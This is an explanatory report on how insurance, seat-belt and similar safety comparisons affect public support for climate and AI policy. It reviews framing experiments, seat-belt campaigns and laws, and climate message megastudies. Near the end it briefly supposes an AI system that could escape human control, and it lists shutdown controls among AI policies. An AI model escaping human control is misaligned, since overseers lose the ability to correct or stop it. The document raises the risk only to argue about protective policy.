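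*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports much the same division in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Nobody can state the odds of a climate or AI catastrophe exactly, and this finding suggests that advocates could win more support by admitting the uncertainty than by quoting a precise small number, though the experiment was about buying insurance and not about policy.

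Willingness to pay a lot for insurance does not always reflect careful judgement. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that changing how a policy was described led consumers to make hypothetical choices that violate basic laws of probability. Their examples from insurance markets suggest that people do the same when spending their own money.

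A division like this matters more to a political campaign than the average does. Suppose 60 people in 100 would pay nothing to avoid a disaster and the other 40 would pay five times the expected loss. The average is twice the expected loss, which sounds like strong demand, but a majority would vote against paying anything.

The experiments may disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment* (1988) argues that judging one option, as people do when they name a price, often gives results inconsistent with choosing between options. Participants in the farm game chose whether to buy at a fixed price, whereas McClelland's participants named their own. A poll that asks how much people would pay to prevent a catastrophe might therefore give different results from one that asks whether they support a policy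 at a stated cost.

### A premium or a sure loss

All these experiments offered people insurance and varied the risk. Others have kept the risk the same and varied the description, which comes closer to testing the insurance frame. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe two problems from a 1982 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. In one, people chose between losing $50 for certain and taking a 25% chance of losing $200. Both options have an expected loss of $50, and 20% chose the certain loss. In the other, people could pay $50 for insurance against a 25% risk of losing $200, and 65% chose to pay.

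Kahneman and Tversky explain this by distinguishing losses from costs. People see a $50 premium as the price of protection, so they mind it less than a sure loss of $50, which brings nothing in return.

Describing a possible loss as a payment can make people more willing to accept it, even when insurance isn't mentioned. Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 students whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. They also asked whether the students would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100. The two offers are identical, but 55 students gave different answers, and 42 of those rejected the gamble and bought the ticket. The ticket may have been more appealing because the $5 looked like a purchase. If so, an advocate could get some of the benefit of the insurance comparison by saying clearly what a carbon tax buys.

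Hershey and Schoemaker found that context had a strong effect, with people more risk averse when a choice was presented as an insurance decision than when the same numbers were presented as a gamble. *An Experimental Study of Insurance Decisions* (Schoemaker and Kunreuther, 1979) had reported similar results. Its data fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually make risky choices, better than expected utility theory, but Schoemaker and Kunreuther thought insurance decisions were more complex than either theory suggests.

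But a 25% chance of losing $200 is not much like a catastrophe. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues compared insurance with gambles at probabilities from 1% to 99% in *Exaggerated Risk* (2009). One group of students made choices such as whether to pay £20 to insure luggage worth £400 or run a 1% risk of losing it. Another group chose between a sure loss of £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400. At the low end of the range, all the choices in the insurance group were risk averse, compared with 90% in the gamble group. At the high end, the figures were 60% and 17%.

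The wording therefore made the least difference at the low probabilities that matter most for the insurance frame. This may be partly because nine in ten choices were already cautious, which left little room for a larger difference. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each group had only 15 students.

Kusev and colleagues attribute the extra caution to memory. In their experiments, people gave a risk more weight when similar events came to mind easily, even though they could see the exact probability. Travellers lose luggage often enough that most people can think of a case. Floods and heatwaves might make the risks of climate change easy to call to mind too. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so calling AI testing "insurance" might not make people as cautious as they are when deciding whether to insure their luggage.

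The premium in these problems also removes the risk entirely, which emissions cuts and AI tests do not. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an agent who offers half-price earthquake insurance that pays only if the earthquake strikes on an odd day of the month. They say most people find such an offer distinctly unattractive. Expected utility theory gives much less reason to dislike partial protection. Under that theory, the household in the earlier example would pay nearly half as much to halve its risk of losing 90 as to eliminate it. Kahneman and Tversky point out that many ordinary precautions, such as new tyres or a burglar alarm, also reduce a danger without eliminating it. Calling a payment "insurance" may make it easier to accept, but that advantage could shrink once people learn how much of the risk remains.

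### Noticing a risk and accepting its cost

The wording experiments don't contradict the farm game. People have to think a risk deserves attention before they weigh the premium. The $50 problem draws their attention to the risk by describing a 25% risk and asking for an answer. A homeowner on a flood plain isn't prompted this way, and may never consider whether the premium is a cost or a loss.

Changing the wording from "sure loss" to "insurance" raised acceptance by 45 percentage points among people who were all considering the risk. If only one person in three gave a risk any thought, and the wording had the same effect on each of them, total acceptance would rise by roughly 15 points. The effect for a rare catastrophe could be even smaller, because the wording made little difference at low probabilities in the experiment by Kusev and colleagues.

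Prospect theory is consistent with people either ignoring unlikely disasters or overpaying to insure against them. According to the theory, people usually give small probabilities too much weight, which should make insurance popular. But when probabilities are very close to zero, "all bets are off", according to *Rediscovering Risk*. One person may treat a 1-in-500 chance as zero while another takes it seriously, and a group with both kinds of people would split as McClelland's bidders did.

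Inattention can't fully explain why people neglect insurance against unlikely disasters. Participants in an experiment by Jaspersen and colleagues were shown every probability and had no other work to distract them, but they still bought less cover against the rarer losses. Perhaps they wanted a policy that was likely to pay out. People could have the same preference about climate or AI risk, even after a message had brought that risk to their attention.

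The insurance frame is likely to seem more persuasive in a message test than in ordinary life, because participants answer questions soon after reading about the risk, while it is still on their minds. A voter who finds the comparison persuasive may not be thinking about the risk at all when they vote months later.

Some rare disasters do hold people's attention for years. Slovic and colleagues give the example of nuclear reactor accidents. They believe that critics of nuclear power react strongly because those critics think a catastrophic accident is quite likely. Few people have first-hand experience of a reactor running safely, and journalists report breakdowns more than uneventful days. If this explanation is right, people stop neglecting a rare disaster when they come to believe that it is not so rare. Communicators who use the insurance frame start by conceding that the disaster is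 unlikely, which may reassure sceptics but also give them a reason to stop thinking about the risk.

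## What did the seat-belt experiments show?

Drivers once had much the same reason to ignore seat belts as homeowners had to ignore floods, because harm was unlikely on any given day. In 1978 Slovic and colleagues estimated that a person's car trip ended in a fatal accident about once in 3.5 million times. About one trip in 100,000 caused an injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident. Most Americans knew that belts prevented injuries, but few wore them.

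The researchers explained this as ordinary learning, in which people tend to repeat whatever brings a reward. Drivers who leave the belt unfastened and arrive safely have saved a little effort without being harmed, and each safe trip reinforces the habit. Drivers who buckle up have put up with some discomfort and see no benefit from it. Peace of mind is supposed to be the immediate reward for insuring oneself, but the researchers thought it was hard to enjoy while driving. Drivers do hear about accidents, but the victims are other people, and in several countries between 75% and 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average.

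Safety officials looked at the same risk across a whole population, where any increase in belt use was certain to save lives. Slovic and colleagues thought both views had some merit. They expected gruesome advertisements to fail, because someone who thinks a crash is virtually impossible has little reason to care how bad it would be. A fear appeal might even make the danger seem less likely. They quoted an earlier reviewer's example that people may believe neglecting their teeth leads to cavities, but not to paralysis or blindness.

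### Forty thousand trips

Their alternative was to describe a lifetime of driving. Americans made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. If each trip carries a probability p of an accident, the chance of getting through n trips without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 40,000 trips, this gives about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Multiplying 40,000 by 1 in 100,000 gives 0.4, which is the average number of disabling injuries per person. The chance of having at least one is lower than 40% because some people have more than one.

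Slovic and colleagues tested the idea on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to read the odds for either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Of the 41 people who read the single-trip odds, four (10%) expected their belt use to change as a result. Of those who read the lifetime odds, 39% expected to wear belts more often. The researchers also asked about a law requiring either belts or air bags. Among people who had read the single-trip odds, 54% supported such a law, compared with 78% of those who had read the lifetime odds.

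The two groups also read different arguments alongside the odds. The group given the single-trip odds read that belts were "just not necessary" and that wearing one was unlikely to be worth the effort. The group given the lifetime odds read that belts were "quite important" and that wearing one was likely to be worth the effort. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of the odds. It also had no group that answered the questions without first reading an argument, so the argument against belts may have reduced support for a law as much as the argument for them increased it.

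The gap of 24 percentage points in support is also imprecise, because each group had only about 40 people. With a standard margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 44 points. All participants later read both arguments, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing, but drivers rarely compare two safety messages side by side.

The researchers measured what people expected to do and did not check whether anyone buckled up. They warned that a favourable attitude might not last through many more safe trips.

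Lifetime odds may change minds, but they don't change whether a belt is worth wearing, because making 40,000 trips multiplies the effort as well as the risk. At five seconds a trip, buckling up takes about 56 hours over a lifetime. Describing the whole period can help people who would otherwise treat one in 3.5 million as zero, but an advocate who quotes the risk over 30 years should also quote the premiums over those 30 years.

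### When small risks add up

The same formula works for any risk that repeats. In 1985 Slovic and colleagues used it to show that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. For a hypothetical catastrophe with a 1% yearly risk, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. That figure is much harder to ignore than 1%, so the calculation is tempting for anyone warning about climate or AI.

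It is valid only if the risk recurs every year, stays the same size, and is independent from one year to the next, meaning that a safe year neither raises nor lowers the risk in the following year. Driving meets these conditions well enough for a rough average, although a drunk driver at night faces a higher risk than a sober one at noon.

A new technology may not meet these conditions. If the danger lies in a single transition, such as the first release of an AI system that could escape human control, and that transition carries a 1% risk, then n is 1 and the total risk is 1%, however long people live with the technology afterwards. A series of increasingly powerful systems, each with its own chance of disaster, would be closer to the driving example, but there is little reason to expect the risk to stay constant. If it starts at 1% a year, the total over 30 years is about 16% if the annual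 risk halves every ten years and about 51% if it doubles every ten years.

It is harder to judge whether the risk in each year is independent, because a stated risk often reflects ignorance about a fact that doesn't change from year to year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is again 1%, but the risk over 30 years is just under 10%, because it can never exceed the chance that the technology is dangerous. Each safe year would also be some evidence that the technology is harmless. An advocate who turns a 1% annual risk into a 26% risk over 30 years therefore has to explain why the yearly risks are independent.

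### The parking attendant

In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Schwalm and Slovic (1982) turned the lifetime odds into prototype radio and television announcements. In the script, a wry announcer tells three drivers that each will make more than 45,000 trips and that one person in three will be "injured seriously". He then asks one of them to volunteer. The original figure covered any injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident, so "seriously" overstated the severity. In some versions, the announcer also asked the drivers to promise to buckle up on every trip.

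The researchers randomly assigned 285 people aged 18 to 23 to eight groups. Four groups heard or saw one version of the lifetime message three times. A fifth received all four versions and then telephoned 16 times over the next month to hear the message again. Of the other three, one watched a film about crash survivors who had worn belts, one watched a film about drunk driving that never mentioned belts, and one received no message. Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after the message and again a month later.

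Participants drove to both sessions, where an observer posing as a parking attendant showed them to a space and recorded whether they were wearing belts as they arrived and left. The table compares his observations with participants' own reports. The self-report column gives the percentage who reported wearing belts more often after a month, minus the percentage who reported wearing them less often.

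| Message | Net self-reported increase | Wearing belts at first arrival | Wearing belts at last departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime odds, television, with promise | 20 points | 12.9% | 29.0% |
| Lifetime odds, radio, with promise | 8 points | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Lifetime odds, television, no promise | 22 points | 17.6% | 22.9% |
| Lifetime odds, radio, no promise | 11 points | 21.2% | 35.5% |
| Lifetime odds, repeated for a month | 29 points | 9.1% | 25.7% |
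| Crash survivors | 6 points | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| Drunk driving | 14 points | 15.2% | 34.4% |
| None | −3 points | 5.9% | 30.3% |

Repeating the lifetime odds worked best according to people's own reports. The attendant saw belt use roughly double overall, from 14.4% to 28.5%, but the largest increase was among people who had received no message, and they had reported a slight fall. With only about 35 people in each group, these figures can't show that the lifetime message backfired, but they provide no evidence that it got more people to buckle up.

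Schwalm and Slovic suspected that the questionnaire caused the increase, because it asked everyone to think about the risks of driving. Participants might also have guessed why the attendant was there. To test this, they asked 30 more people to drive in and answer questions about video games while the attendant watched as before. Only one arrived wearing a belt, and only that person left wearing one. In the main study, overall use had already risen to about 25% by the end of the first session. The attendant alone therefore probably didn't cause the increase, though he may have had some effect on people who knew they were in a seat-belt study.

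A month later, 87% of those who had received a single version of the message correctly recalled the one-in-three figure. Many disliked the promise, however, and called it "sophomoric" and "Boy Scout-ish", which sounds like mild reactance. Some also wanted to know how much a belt would improve their chances, but the announcement didn't include a figure for this.

The messages did little to increase support for laws. A month later, every group had on balance become less favourable to fining people who didn't wear belts. Support for requiring air bags or automatic belts in new cars rose by a net 11 points among people who heard the lifetime odds repeatedly, but it rose by 14 points among those who had watched the drunk-driving film. Slovic and colleagues had found a gap in support for mandatory protection in 1978, but the lifetime odds did not consistently reproduce it.

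Slovic's published accounts of this study do not quite agree. A 1985 review by Slovic and colleagues cited it as a sign that such messages "can increase actual seat belt use", but only the self-reports support that claim, not the attendant's observations. In January of the same year, Slovic (1985) had published a Wall Street Journal article titled *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*. By October, according to Altman's *Determining Risks with Statistics* (1985), Slovic was calling the announcements "one more flop" in a long list of failures and supporting compulsory belt use. The attendant's observations fit this harsher assessment better.

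### What the laws did

An earlier attempt to force people to wear seat belts had failed. Carmakers had been required to fit belts since the late 1960s, and for a time new cars would not start until the people in front had fastened theirs. Schwalm and Slovic report that nearly 30% of drivers named this device among the features they liked least in their new car. Congress removed the requirement for it, and later removed the requirement for a continuous warning buzzer.

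Laws requiring people to wear seat belts lasted longer. New York passed the first in the United States in 1984. That year the federal government told carmakers to install air bags or automatic belts unless belt-use laws covered two thirds of the population. This prompted many other states to pass such laws, and by the end of 1999, 49 states had them.

Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues (2001) reviewed 33 studies of seat-belt laws in *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts*. In the ten studies based on direct observation, belt use rose by a median of 33 percentage points. In the six that counted deaths, deaths fell by a median of 9%. Most of the 33 studies had no comparison group, and belt use was already rising, so the laws may not have caused the whole increase. The reviewers tried to limit this problem by comparing belt use after each law with the last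 measurement before it.

Enforcement also mattered. Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others let them issue a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Safety Belts*, a summary from the same review programme, reports that observed belt use was a median of 14 points higher under the stricter laws. It also reports a median gain of 16 points from extra enforcement campaigns, which were publicised to varying degrees. People also learn from a well-publicised law what others expect of them, so these studies can't separate the fear of a fine from the influence of a new norm.

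Persuasion can still help. In *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 218 young adults who didn't always wear seat belts to either six weeks of automated text messages or a control group. At the end, 41% of those who received the messages reported always wearing a belt, compared with 20% of the control group. The difference is large, but it is based on self-reports, which also made the lifetime message look effective in 1982. The trial also took place long after wearing a belt had become normal.

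Dinh-Zarr and colleagues put seat-belt use at 14% in 1983, 49% in 1990 and 71% in 2000. By 2025 it had reached 91.3% among adults in front seats, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). In 1983, an advocate who likened a policy to wearing a seat belt would have been comparing it to something that about six in seven Americans didn't do. The comparison relies on an acceptance of seat belts that developed mostly after wearing them became compulsory.

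Public opinion of the laws appears to have changed too. When states first proposed them, opponents often objected that they interfered with personal freedom, and about a third of Schwalm and Slovic's young participants strongly opposed the measures they were asked about. By around 2000, 86% of Americans aged 16 and over supported belt laws. These surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions, and they can't show whether the laws changed opinion or growing approval made the laws easier to pass. Argument must have played some part, because someone had to persuade legislators to pass the laws.

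Habit probably explains some of today's seat-belt use. NHTSA found that 91.9% of front-seat occupants wore belts in states where police can stop a driver solely for not wearing one, compared with 88.7% in states where they cannot or where adults are not required to wear one. Most states in the second group still have a belt law, so the small gap does not show that people would have adopted belts without one.

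## Do insurance and disaster-preparation comparisons change views on climate?

Most people now accept fire insurance and seat belts, and an advocate can compare climate policy to them in the hope that people will accept it too. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether this works. The nearest experiment compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house, but it did not measure those readers' views on policy. Tests of other comparisons, and of other arguments for climate policy, can suggest how large an effect to expect.

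### A house, a patient and a jury

The house comparison comes from Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*. The researchers thought education about climate change focused on established facts and neglected the uncertain risks people must weigh when deciding what to do. They hoped comparisons with familiar situations would help. They cited a 2010 Washington Post editorial headed "Climate insurance" as an example of the disaster comparison.

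In June 2015, researchers recruited 400 American adults online and had each read one of four texts. One compared climate change to a disease, with the reader as the patient's guardian. Another compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house against disasters such as flood and fire, and a third put the reader on a jury. These three texts were about 350 words long. The control text described climate change without a comparison. The researchers excluded 47 people who could not identify which comparison, if any, they had read. Of the remaining 353, 89 had read the house text and 92 the control.

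The house text differs slightly from the insurance frame, because protecting a house is more like cutting emissions than buying fire insurance is.

Participants rated how much the text had helped them think about climate change, took a short quiz on its causes, and estimated what share of climate scientists believe that humans are mainly responsible. They also rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements covering seven points that the researchers considered important for decisions about climate change. The table shows how far each text moved average agreement compared with the control, and whether the researchers thought each point also applies to protecting a house.

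| Statement about climate change | Does protecting a house share this feature? | House text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is happening and humans are largely responsible | Not necessarily | +0.03 | +0.21 |
| It will get worse without action | Not necessarily | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| It is hard to reverse | Yes | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| It may cause catastrophes greater than any seen before | Not necessarily | +0.09 | +0.29 |
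| It is hard to predict when and where serious damage will occur | Yes | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| The activities that cause it also bring comfort and convenience | Yes, in that safety has a cost | +0.22 | +0.17 |
| Stopping it would be very disruptive | Yes, in that safety has a cost | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Reducing its causes reduces all its harmful effects | In part | +0.31 | +0.31 |

Only the differences of 0.29 or more are statistically significant by the usual standard. The house text therefore changed agreement with just one statement, that reducing the causes of climate change is important because other measures deal with only one effect at a time. Agreement changed by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

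Readers of the house text therefore moved towards self-protection. This is mildly reassuring, because the comparison might have persuaded them that preparing for the damage is enough.

The result is weak evidence, though. All three comparisons increased agreement with the same statement, and the courtroom text did so the most, by 0.50, so the effect probably had little to do with houses. The researchers wrote the texts to cover all seven points, so readers may have agreed with what they had just read. The researchers also compared the house text with the control on ten measures, counting the quiz and the estimate of scientific agreement. If the text had no effect on any measure and the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

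The result on uncertainty is more discouraging for advocates. The researchers expected the house comparison to convey that the damage is hard to predict, but agreement with this idea barely changed, perhaps because it already averaged 3.9 out of 5.

Participants did find the house text more helpful than the control, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They rated the courtroom text 0.42 points above the control and the medical text 0.77 points above it.

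### The missing effect on conservatives

Political ideology predicted people's answers much better than the texts did. Agreement that reducing the causes of climate change is important rose by 0.30 points with each step on a five-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The two ends of the scale therefore differed by about 1.2 points, four times the effect of the house text.

The medical text narrowed this gap. Conservatives who read it agreed with five of the eight statements more strongly than conservatives in the control group did, by 0.45 to 0.58 points, while liberals' answers hardly changed. Raimi and colleagues found no such pattern with the house text, although Shultz and Spross had hoped to reach conservatives by talking about insurance. But only 89 people of all political views read the house text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on conservatives.

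The researchers judged the house text unpromising and left it out of their second study, the only one in which they asked about policy. This was reasonable, since they mainly wanted to improve people's understanding of climate change. But the insurance argument is meant to increase support for policy, and questions about whether humans cause climate change or whether it will get worse don't measure that. A text could therefore fail every test in the first study and still increase support for policy.

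### A helpful comparison that changed no policy views

In the second study, conducted in December 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 200 people to the medical text or the control and analysed the answers of 190. They repeated the earlier questions and added some about policy. One asked participants to place themselves on a seven-point scale between acting quickly and waiting "until we know that there are real dangers", which is nearly the same choice that the insurance argument addresses. Participants also rated their support for nine policies, including an international treaty, a fuel tax based on emissions, subsidies for renewable energy and more nuclear power plants.

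The medical text had no detectable effect on any of these answers among either conservatives or liberals, although participants rated it 0.69 points more helpful than the control. Because they found the comparison helpful without changing their views on policy, there is good reason to be wary of polls that ask people which message they like best.

Most of the text's effects on beliefs disappeared too, except that liberals became more likely to agree that the damage is hard to predict. Raimi and colleagues suggest that warm June weather may have made conservatives more receptive in the first study, or that the presidential campaign may have made people's politics more prominent by December. A simpler explanation is that the groups were small. With about 95 people per group, a study has only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so two such studies can easily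 disagree by chance.

When the researchers combined both studies, the medical text's largest average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, on the importance of reducing the causes. With an effect of that size, the average reader of the medical text would score higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. Among conservatives, the effects on five statements were between 0.22 and 0.30 standard deviations, but for four of them the margin of error included zero.

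The researchers were reluctant to conclude that comparisons can't change policy views, because the medical text in the second study had barely changed the beliefs that might influence those views. They recommended about 250 people per group for future studies. By the usual two-sided calculation, reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 400 per group.

### Comparisons in a single sentence

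Politicians and campaigners seldom have room for 350 words, and Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested much shorter comparisons in a 2014 experiment described in Mother Jones' *How to Convince a Republican* (2014). Their message was that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. They divided 1,104 people into 11 groups: one read the plain sentence, one saw a pie chart, eight read versions with a comparison, and a control group received no message. One comparison first asked whether readers would believe 97% of doctors who concluded that their child was sick. Everyone estimated the level of scientific agreement before and after.

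The plain sentence raised people's estimates by about 18 percentage points, and the pie chart raised them by about 14. The comparisons also raised estimates, but all by less than the sentence or the chart.

This experiment isolates the effect of a comparison better than the one by Raimi and colleagues, because the doctor version only added a question before the plain sentence. Adding the question did not help and may have made the message less effective. However, each group had only about 100 people, and the doctor question gives a reason to trust experts, not a reason to pay for protection. Raimi and colleagues also thought that one sentence might not be enough for readers to work out how a familiar situation applies to climate change.

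Knowing what scientists believe also doesn't necessarily lead people to support a policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers gave some of their 10,527 participants messages about scientific agreement. The standard message reduced misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it strengthened beliefs about climate change by no more than 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. The insurance frame would skip the steps of correcting misperceptions and strengthening beliefs, but whether that makes it more effective is untested.

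### Other reasons for the same policy

Researchers have directly tested how several of campaigners' other arguments for climate policy affect support for it. In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, who were randomly assigned texts justifying climate policy by the risks it would reduce or by other benefits, such as jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. They then measured participants' support for government policy and willingness to act themselves.

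The choice of justification made very little difference, and none of the average effects was statistically significant. In the first experiment, some of the larger estimates were negative effects among people who did not consider climate change serious. The alternative arguments may have put them off, but this could also have been chance.

Bernauer and McGrath argue that people in such an experiment have already heard many claims about climate policy, and that their politics and circumstances shape their views more than another text can. They advise policymakers to keep justifying climate policy mainly as a way to reduce climate risk, because time and public attention are limited and the benefit of using other justifications is uncertain.

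An insurance frame still presents climate risk as the reason to act, but it makes a different claim about how certain people need to be before acting. These experiments are therefore less a test of this frame than a warning that any effect may be small. An incidental finding was that a considerable share of the people who did not think climate change was a serious problem still supported government action. This is the position the insurance argument supports, and they held it without being told that climate policy was insurance.

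### When someone argues back

In most framing experiments, participants hear only one side. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) gave some participants both. In the study, 1,591 Americans each read one of ten invented news articles. Some articles argued, in about 300 words, that cutting emissions would benefit the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfill the Christian duty to care for creation. Five of the ten ended with a 142-word summary of the usual claims made by people who deny human-caused climate change.

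The economic argument raised agreement that emissions cuts would be good for the economy by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.83 points with the denial text added. The security argument had a similar effect on views about security, with an increase of 1.00 point alone and 0.66 when the denial text followed it. But of the four arguments, only the economic one increased general support for cutting emissions. By analogy, an insurance frame could easily persuade people that climate policy resembles insurance without increasing their support for it.

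The denial text had broader effects, reducing belief in climate change, trust in the evidence, awareness of the consequences and support for emissions cuts. The estimates imply that it lowered support by about 0.6 points among the most conservative participants and 0.3 among moderates, but hardly changed it among the most liberal. It was less than half as long as the positive arguments, and the researchers suggest it worked because its claims were already familiar.

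The insurance argument might hold up better against denial than arguments that depend on the science being settled. McCright and colleagues measured support partly with the statement that it is prudent to wait for more research, and the insurance comparison responds directly to that claim. But nobody has tested the two against each other. An opponent could also argue that the premium is too high, without disputing the science.

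They also describe a 2011 experiment in which Morton and colleagues tested messages that stressed the possible losses from climate change. People were more willing to act when the messages presented the effects as fairly certain than when they presented them as highly uncertain. This gives advocates more reason for caution about insurance comparisons, which usually present a severe loss as something that may never happen. In the insurance experiments discussed earlier, people were willing to pay more when the odds were left ambiguous. Uncertainty may therefore make people more willing to buy insurance but less willing to support a carbon tax.

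### How much any short message can do

Since 2024, researchers have published several megastudies, which test many messages at once on the same outcomes. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports one with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. The most effective approach raised belief in climate change by 2.3%.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated earlier experiments on three well-known strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The insurance frame is a request to pay, so the donation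 result may be more relevant, although voting for a policy that everyone pays for is different from donating on one's own.

Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well regardless of party. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives need a special argument, and it makes it more likely that conservatives' response to the medical text in 2015 was due to chance.

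Larger effects are possible when researchers ask people to do something specific. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured advocacy, such as committing to join a climate group or share information. The most consistently effective approach raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. It described successful campaigns and the emotional rewards of taking part, and included a task in which participants wrote about their own experience. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure also worked, including among Republicans, so theme may still matter for some audiences. Both approaches required participants to do more than read a comparison, while the insurance frame normally gives readers nothing to do except approve of a policy.

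If the insurance comparison were as effective as a typical message in these trials, only a large experiment would detect its effect. Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax and the comparison raises that by 3 percentage points. Researchers asking a yes-or-no question would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Raimi and colleagues' study, 89 people read the house text. Even a small effect would be worth knowing about, because a 3-point gain could decide a close referendum.

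The most encouraging result for advocates comes from a test of related language. FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social problems, tested messages about climate and the oceans on more than 7,000 registered American voters. It reports that appeals to "Protection" and "Responsible Management" shifted both attitudes and policy opinions in the intended direction. It also found that messages worked better when they explained, step by step, how causes lead to effects. Responsible management is close to the prudence that the insurance comparison is meant to evoke, so an advocate might be able to appeal to prudence without mentioning insurance. The test leaves open whether adding the comparison would strengthen that appeal.

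### Insurance as a bill to reduce

Some campaigners instead mention insurance because climate change is making it more expensive. Sagatelova, Becker and de la Fuente report a survey on this message in *Have Rising Insurance Rates Made Americans More Supportive of Climate Action?* In July and August 2025, the think tank Third Way and the polling firm Impact Research questioned 1,000 people likely to vote in 2026, plus 600 more in five southern states where storms and premiums are a particular concern.

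Only 10% of respondents, and 14% of those in the Southeast, chose the message about insurance costs as the most effective. As a reason for climate action, respondents preferred "preventing natural disasters" to "lowering insurance costs" by 12 points. The most popular messages warned that parts of the country could become unlivable and appealed to the safety of future generations.

The message promised to lower an existing bill instead of asking for a new payment, so this was not a test of the insurance frame. People could be tired of paying for home insurance and still think it sensible to have it. They could also want lower premiums but reject the idea that a carbon tax is a kind of insurance premium.

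The survey's method also limits what it can show about the message it did test. The message respondents like best is not necessarily the one that changes minds, as the medical text's high ratings for helpfulness showed. A 10% share would be average if respondents were choosing among ten messages, but poor if they were choosing among four. Strong support for investing in clean energy manufacturing rose by seven points nationally after respondents saw the messages, but they saw several, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase any one message caused.

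The survey suggests that this is an awkward time to present climate policy as an insurance premium. Respondents cared more about relief from high prices than about what caused them, and Sagatelova and colleagues found that groceries were respondents' biggest financial worry. In the Southeast, 51% of people with homeowners' insurance called it a big expense.

A promise to lower premiums through climate policy also makes little sense to the many people who don't think global warming has raised them. In a spring 2025 national survey of 1,040 Americans, 69% thought disasters were raising the cost of homeowners' insurance, but only 48% thought global warming was, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *About half of Americans understand that global warming is increasing homeowners insurance*. Among Republicans, the figures were 68% and 27%.

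## How are fire insurance, seat belts and brakes used to argue about AI?

Insurance is one of several everyday safety comparisons used in debates about AI, and most of the others come from transport. Each comparison favours some policies and leaves others out. The last two in the table come from people who doubt that AI needs strict rules in advance.

| Comparison | Claim | Policy it favours | What it leaves out |
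|---|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | A small cost is worth paying against an unlikely disaster | Spending on safety research and testing | Refusing to build the technology |
| Seat belts, product inspection | The technology should go ahead with protection | Safety standards, approval before release | Halting development |
| Brakes | Someone must be able to stop it | Shutdown controls, agreed slowdowns | Deciding in advance not to start |
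| Boarding an aircraft | Nobody should accept a stated chance of a crash | A delay or ban until the technology is safe | The benefits of the trip, and what happens if others fly |
| Motors | Danger depends on what people build with the technology | Rules for particular applications | Rules for the most capable models |
| Early cars | People accept dangerous technology for its benefits | Rules that follow experience | Protection against a first accident that nobody survives |

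### Paying for protection

The Effective Altruism Forum post that defended spending $1 trillion on AI safety used the logic of insurance without using the word. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones explicitly started from insurance. The United States values preventing one death at about $10 million, so reducing one person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, or $10,000 a year for ten years. By the same reasoning, eliminating a 1% risk of extinction for about 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. That is roughly a year of the country's economic output, and it counts only Americans alive today. Like Weitzman's climate figures, it is an upper limit on worthwhile spending, not an estimate of what eliminating the risk would cost.

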